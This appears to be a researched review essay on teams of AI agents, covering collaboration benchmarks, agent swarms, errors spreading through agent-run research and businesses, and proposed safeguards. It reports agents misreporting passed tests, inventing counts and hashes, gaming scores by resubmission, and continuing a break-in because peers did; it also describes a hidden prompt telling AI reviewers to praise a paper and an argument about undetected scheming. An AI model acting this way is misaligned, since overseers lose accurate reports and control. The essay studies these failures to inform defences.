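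The newest evidence is more favourable to capable models, at least on sharing facts. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, each in a small team where one teammate followed a script. In the information tests, this teammate knew the decisive fact but did not realise that it mattered, so the model had to ask for it. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tests, and open-weight models passed 30 per cent. The results include only tasks that a model could solve alone when given all the facts, so the gap does not simply reflect differences in reasoning ability.

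This agrees with the result for Mythos 5 and suggests that the 2025 finding, based on models no newer than GPT-5, may be out of date. But the teammate shared its fact when the model asked properly, whereas in a group of real models every member needs to know what to ask and what to volunteer.

Leading models were much worse at holding a position under pressure. In negotiations where both sides should have looked for the best joint deal, a teammate pushed for a worse split and threatened to walk away. The leading models found the best deal in 14 per cent of these tests and accepted the teammate's split in 81 per cent. The deals were still worth 95 per cent of the best possible total. But models that were better teammates in other respects gave in more often, as did models that spent more effort on reasoning. An agent with a decisive fact needs to resist similar pressure when three colleagues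 have already agreed.

Wu and colleagues found the same weakness when models inherited mistakes. They had a model take over work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. The leading models handled 81 per cent of these cases correctly, compared with 97 per cent when they did the same tasks from the start. In 44 of 165 coding cases, the cheat remained in the finished program. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, noticed that a test was faulty but kept a line that passed it by giving a wrong answer, and reported that all tests passed. Across all dimensions of teamwork, 62 per cent of the leading models' failures came after they had noticed the problem.

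### A chief executive in name only

In the August experiments, Anthropic also tried organising the agents, though less thoroughly. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt just told them to form teams. Another prescribed teams, such as programmers, artists and play testers. A third named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

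Anthropic reports that the prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

Besides the quality of the games, the researchers measured what share of pull requests (proposed code changes) were merged into the main version, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Both measures differed greatly between models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but few were merged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs merged, but mainly because their agents stayed out of each other's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared code and still got most of their changes merged.

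Neither measure counts mistakes, so a CEO could have halved the number of bugs without changing either figure. An agent that never opens a colleague's file avoids conflicts but cannot notice errors in it. The published charts also average the three prompts together, so a reader cannot check how small the difference between them was. A modest improvement is also easy to miss when every game is bad.

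In this test, a sentence in a prompt was not enough to make a swarm of agents produce a good game. An unsigned commentary, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), argues that the CEO had a title but no power to cancel work, control a budget or keep the official list of tasks. That is the commentator's inference, but it would explain why this CEO did less than the Google benchmarks' coordinators, which handed out the work and combined the results.

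Two other studies suggest that a real structure can help. In the wildfire simulations, *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* reports that organising the agents improved performance by a similar proportion for all the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares a single agent, five equal agents, and a lead agent that could create, instruct and delete subordinates, on the task of rebuilding 166 programs without seeing the source code. The five equals reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent needed, and the lead agent's team ended with the highest score. Both kinds of team used more tokens than the single agent. The lead could create any number of subordinates, so its advantage may have come from their number and not from the hierarchy. The subordinates saw only the lead's instructions, so they could not have noticed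 if it had misread the task.

### 45 agents looking for flaws

One experiment included peer review, one of the institutions that Anthropic mentions as a remedy for misplaced trust. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had the same prompt, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

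Running on Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, to which the independent agents were restricted. In the core code alone, the swarm found about 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3. Anthropic considers these yields comparable, as does Anderson. The model mattered more, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

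Much of the swarm's higher total therefore came from more computing and the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. The agents used that freedom well, building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. They specialised even though they started with identical prompts, so copies of a model do not always do the same thing when they can see what others are working on.

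The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The swarm's 45 agents read each other's reports but still overlooked flaws that the same model could find when told where to look. Using both methods would catch more flaws than using either alone.

These numbers are little evidence of whether the reviewers stopped false reports. Peer review was only one difference between the swarm and the independent agents. The swarm also had a forum, could choose where to search, and was a different size. The published results do not include how many reports the reviewers or the arbiter rejected. The task was also forgiving, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. A fair test of peer review would run the same 45 agents with and without it, and have people check a sample of the flaws each swarm reported.

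## Shared errors in research and companies run by agents (2026)

When 45 agents searched software for flaws and one agent missed a flaw, the other agents' findings were still valid. In research, though, an error can undermine later results that rest on it.

Agents now do a lot of research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI research, the first of its publicly released models to get that rating. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model's effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer. Agents also run shops and a café, where a false note can lead to a wrong order or payment.

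### What agents read and review

The scientific literature contains a growing number of references to papers that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited work that did not exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the tools caused it. An agent that copies such a reference without checking that the paper exists makes the invented paper look more established.

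Agents that review papers can also fail together. Retraction Watch reports that an investigator, Nick Brown, found tiny text hidden in a paper's figure, in the same colour as the graph, instructing any AI reviewer to give the paper a good review. A biomechanics journal published the paper, and the publisher later retracted it. If a journal used three copies of one model as reviewers, all three might follow the same hidden instruction, so their agreement would not be evidence that the paper was good.

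### An experiment with nothing to compare

In 2025, the AI Village's agents had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that they chose to study how trustworthy people find AI recommendations. Claude Opus 4.1 planned 90 experimental conditions (versions of the test) and 126 participants, which would have left fewer than two people per condition unless each person went through more than one.

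The agents recruited 39 people, but the survey that Opus wrote left out the experimental conditions. Without different versions to compare, the answers could not show what makes people trust an AI. The agents discovered this only after collecting the responses, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all tested the survey beforehand. Filling in the form could show whether it worked, but to notice the missing comparison, an agent would have had to check the survey against the plan. By then the plan had changed, because the organisers had asked the agents to reconsider a design that promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval the agents did not have. Tekofsky thinks the agents lost track of their goal while scaling down the design and merged the recruitment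 form with the experiment.

The team included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so using different models did not prevent the mistake. GPT-5 had made another survey, which Tekofsky found more sensible although it also contained false promises, but it never showed this survey to the other agents. Gemini eventually wrote a report criticising every error in the experiment, so at least one agent could recognise what was wrong, but it did so too late.

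Gemini's false belief that its computer was full of bugs led o3 to start a shared list of bugs. o3 spent almost the whole two weeks on this list and reached 26 bugs, mostly with GPT-5's help. Its final report included a graph in which Google Drive links stopped working after the sixth use. Tekofsky suspects that the agents had themselves damaged the links when shortening their memory files, and that o3 made up the counts. The agents could have tested the claim by saving one link in a file and opening it seven times.

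### The 17,311 results

Failure-First, a small AI safety project that uses several agents, found a similar problem in its own records. Its main statistics file listed 17,311 test results as graded by a language model and 220 as ungraded, but a person who queried the database found 10,944 graded and 6,342 ungraded.

The total in the file was 17,531 instead of 17,286, close enough that checking it would have revealed little. The first agent may have counted results graded in another way, but this is a guess because Failure-First could not identify the session in which the number originated.

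It is clearer how the number survived. Agents that updated the file changed its "Last verified" date but copied the number. At least once, an agent "verified" the number by comparing the file with a second file whose figures came from the first, so the two were bound to agree. Failure-First partly blames its own instructions, which encouraged agents to finish tasks efficiently and made a fresh database query look like wasted work.

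A wrong count like this can distort later results even if nobody quotes it. Suppose the graders had found 2,000 unsafe answers. That would be about 18 per cent of the results actually graded, but an agent that divided by 17,311 would report less than 12 per cent. A second agent could check the division and still miss the error, because the arithmetic is correct.

Failure-First compares its agents to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and relied on what Enron's managers told it. The comparison is fair, and it shows that people make this mistake too. Failure-First claims that agent teams are structurally prone to the problem, but it describes only one case and sells services related to its research, so the claim needs evidence from elsewhere. The Village provides some, since its agents also treated notes about a document as evidence of the document.

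### One sign error, three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) confirms that the three shared an error. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. The papers therefore failed because later work reused one faulty result, not because the model made the same mistake three times.

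OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more errors.

The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, and most needed only repairs. OpenAI knew which papers used the faulty construction, so it could withdraw all three together. In the wider literature, dozens of later papers often remain in place after a retraction, because nobody has recorded which depend on the retracted result and which only mention it.

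### Fields with a checker

The proof checker for Lean, a formal language for mathematics, will reject a step that a wrong sign has made invalid, no matter how many agents have approved it. Readers have to find such mistakes themselves when a proof is written only in ordinary text.

Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means what the mathematicians intended. A definition might leave out a case, and the proof would then correctly prove a different theorem. Somebody still has to read the definitions and the theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

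Machine learning has a weaker check, because researchers can measure whether a method works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and shared their results on a forum. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests but were never told about another test, which the researchers used to check whether the improvement was real. For all ten kinds, the model trained with the top method did better on the hidden test than the untrained model.

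Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 had been equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the highest-scoring one would have looked about eight points better than it was.

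Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. The monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it could have missed any cheating that the model does not recognise.

The agents' ideas were also very similar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research. The similarity did little visible harm, since groups that tried a wider range of ideas did not score higher. On two of the ten kinds, the agents changed approach because another one scored better. In a field without scores, a reader could easily mistake 98 per cent agreement for independent confirmation.

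### Fields that rest on judgement

Deciding which research project to start is one task without such a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose between safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

The researchers often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before discussion. After discussion it was 68 per cent, counting only the ratings they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would make the same choice on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

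The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. This is barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, as the margin of error is about ten points either way. The model agreed with them on 69 per cent of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question.

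Baig and colleagues have some evidence for why. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it, and presumably too little on whether the project was likely to work. A team of agents with this tendency could unanimously choose the weaker project.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although they are among the leading models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues caution against ranking the models because there were so few pairs.

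A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test gave nobody enough time. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Both might do better with more effort. Experienced researchers can also agree on a project that later fails, so a choice that matches theirs can still be wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then judged the proposals against papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer swayed by good presentation would therefore overrate the AI proposals.

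Models show poor judgement in engineering as well as research. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51 per cent on two sets of research choices, and 58 and 36 per cent on two sets of engineering choices. Engineers, however, can often discover a bad choice by running the program.

### Could a safety assessment be wrong without anyone noticing?

If agents take over safety research, they will have to help judge whether the next model is safe to release, a question that no test can settle directly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the result could be confidence in a wrong answer, even if every agent is trying to help.

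In their example, agents write ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are independent, scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is scheming. Each paper has a 90 per cent chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe, and a 30 per cent chance if it is scheming. A reassuring paper then makes the odds of safety three times better. If all ten papers are reassuring and independent, the remaining chance of scheming is

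1 / (1 + 4 × 3¹⁰) ≈ 1 in 236,000.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model looks just as reassuring as a safe one. Ten reassuring papers are then only about ten times as likely if the model is safe, so the chance of scheming is

1 / (1 + 4 × 10) ≈ 1 in 41.

More papers based on the same theory would barely change this chance, but a single equally reliable paper that did not use the theory would reduce it to about 1 in 121.

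Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents might be worse than people in this respect. Copies of a model share weights and training data. Training also rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents may make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model being tested. When agents start designing safety metrics themselves, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that tries to improve the score on it.

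Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share errors too. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected this belief. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research the correction could come too late, because a developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

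Agents can also repeat each other's work cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the cost of computing, so a human hour cost more than 37 times as much as an agent hour. Agents could repeat every experiment before building on it, which few human laboratories can afford to do.

Repeating a study guards well against bad luck, programming errors and invented numbers, but much less against an assumption the agents share. In the example, if another ten agents repeated all ten papers and got the same results, the chance of scheming would still be about 1 in 41.

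How often this would happen is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about future research and do not measure how closely agents' errors match. They suggest tests, including one in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. Chen and colleagues do not answer the question either, because they studied problems that existing tests can measure, and they acknowledge that harder research may be different.

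### Shops, a café and a fake letter

Andon Labs has expanded from the vending machine at Anthropic to whole businesses. At the vending machine, a manager agent called Seymour Cash reviewed another agent's decisions. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés where a lead agent oversees sub-agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Luna, the lead agent at Andon Market in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers for the shop. A café in Sweden passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities.

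Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told Fortune that he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better than the agents. He was less positive about the shop and the café, which involve contractors, staff and city regulators. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but his view that agents do better in simpler businesses fits later events.

Before a conference in June, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. One journalist sent it a fake letter, on hotel letterhead, that named senior Fortune staff. Vendo rejected the letter, whereas the agents running the shop at the Wall Street Journal had eventually accepted forged board minutes. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the Journal's reporters had weeks to keep pressing the agents.

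Vendo did worse at ordinary record-keeping. With dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

Lichtenberg does not report any error passing from one agent to another in these businesses, but one could. If a purchasing agent recorded that it had bought coffee beans when it had not, the agent dealing with customers could promise coffee and the logistics agent could plan for the delivery. Their records would all agree, so the lead agent would find no contradiction until someone checked the stock. It would be better to record the supplier's order number than just to record that the beans were bought.

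### When every copy fails

A company usually copes with one employee's bad day because the others are fine. It can't count on the others being fine if its agents are copies of one model in similar situations, and replacing a failing agent with another copy might bring back the same fault.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, is especially worried about agents that have no lasting bad goal but start to misbehave because of something in their context. When one copy does this, he argues, others are likely to follow. Tests of a single agent in ordinary situations could miss this risk, and so could safety assessments that only check for a consistent hidden goal.

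The behaviour can spread through the agents' own messages as well as through a shared codebase or website. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test gave what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. However, Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, although he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. He also accepts that such failures are less dangerous than agents deliberately plotting together.

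The distinction between error and misbehaviour may not matter much to a business. If a supplier's web page misleads every purchasing agent in a chain of shops, all the shops could order the wrong stock at once. Shen and colleagues found that a team can fail even when no member is faulty, so checking each agent separately would not be enough.

### Four safeguards

The table applies the main proposals to the three research cases.

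| Safeguard | Survey without conditions | 17,311 results | Sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different companies | Did not prevent it | Would help only if they queried the database | Might help |
| A recorded source for each claim | Would help little | Would have exposed it | Would show which papers to withdraw |
| Independent replication | Would help if the replicator started from the plan | Would have exposed it | Would help if the replicator wrote a new proof |
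| Human audit | Would help if it came before recruitment | Exposed it | Would help, but takes expert time |

Monitoring agents with models from another family, as Anderson proposes, should help with faults specific to one model, such as a vulnerability to a particular hidden instruction. It helps less with errors that models from different companies share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research can also go wrong because everyone uses the same methods or the same human reviewers. Anderson adds that using a monitor to grade agents during training can teach them to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect.

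Failure-First proposes that an agent should have to query the database before it marks a number as verified, and should store a hash of the query and its result. Every verified number would also have an expiry date. A program outside the agents' control would need to write the hash, because an agent can make one up, as o3 did for the missing contact list. Even a genuine hash shows only that somebody ran a query, and the query might count the wrong thing. Of the four safeguards, this one is probably the most worthwhile for everyday business records, since most already have a source, such as a bank statement or a supplier's receipt.

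Replication is most useful when the second agent cannot see how the first did the work. An agent that reruns the original code will repeat any mistake in it. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. That description is a better starting point for a replicator than the code.

Keeping agents apart may make them less effective, however. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one test, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 23 per cent when they could read each other's results. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. A laboratory could let most agents share results and keep a few apart to check the important findings.

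A human audit found the error at Failure-First by checking the database, which a careful reading of the agents' report could not have replaced. People cannot check everything agents produce, and random samples are poor at finding rare errors. An auditor would have had to read 456 randomly chosen manuscripts out of 722 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the three that were withdrawn. It makes more sense to start with the results that most other work depends on, but auditors can identify these only if the agents have recorded what they relied on.

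Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. People would then have less to read, but they would have to trust the agents to preserve what matters, including the doubts.

A company can also limit the damage from errors that nobody catches. Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the two workers in San Francisco and guarantees their pay, so a mistake in the agent's accounts should not cost them their wages.
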